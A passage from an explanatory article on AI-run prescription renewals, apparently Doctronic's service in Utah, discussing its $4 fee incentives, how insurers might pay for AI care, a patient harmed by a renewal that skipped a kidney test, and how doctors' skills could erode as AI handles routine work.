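Doctronic avoids the problem by charging patients $4 directly. That is far less than most people would pay for an appointment, which helps patients without insurance. But two minutes of a doctor's time, at $120 an hour, would use up the whole fee, so the company has a strong financial reason to end the phase in which doctors check everything. Its other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. That may be good for patients, but the company also earns more if the AI approves more, so someone outside the company should check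 the results.

Insurers would have to choose what to pay for, and none of the obvious choices would have protected the woman. A fee for each renewal would have paid for the harmful one. With a fixed monthly fee for managing her blood pressure, the company would have kept more of the fee by skipping a blood test. Payment by results could have rewarded the company while her kidneys got worse, because her blood pressure may have been perfectly controlled. A better contract would also require the tests that detect the drug's known harms.

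Paying for AI care too early could leave some patients with no alternative to a cheap service. Refusing to pay for it at all would limit it to people who can pay for it themselves, so some of those who have the most trouble seeing a doctor would miss out.

### What doctors still have to be able to do

Emanuel accepts that hospitals must keep doctors who can work through an AI outage. That would take more than a few specialists in reserve, because doctors would have to be able to question and examine patients, recognize who is dangerously ill, read basic blood tests and heart tracings, and prescribe common drugs safely. They would also need the manual skills that the JAMA article leaves to humans. Those skills depend on judgment too, because a surgeon who finds something unexpected has to decide immediately what to do.

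Doctors learn much of this through routine work. A trainee who renews a blood pressure drug under a good supervisor learns to ask when the patient last had a kidney test. If an AI took over renewals at the rate Doctronic's does, doctors would see only the 28 in every 100 that it passed on. New doctors would face these harder cases with less practice on simple ones. If the system went down, all 100 would come back to doctors at once, and the woman's renewal might go to a doctor who had never handled an ordinary one.

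AI could also help with training. Many doctors spend hours on renewals long after they have stopped learning from them, and trainees could spend that time examining patients or practicing procedures. Nobody knows how much unaided practice a doctor needs, and the main evidence that skills fade with AI comes from colonoscopy. Medical schools and hospitals could start by having trainees do a set number of renewals without AI, testing doctors' unaided skills every year or two, and rehearsing for outages.

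Doctors' skills deserve attention before AI takes over the work because they are the hardest part to restore afterward. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic in a day, but training a doctor takes years and requires older doctors who still know how to do the job.
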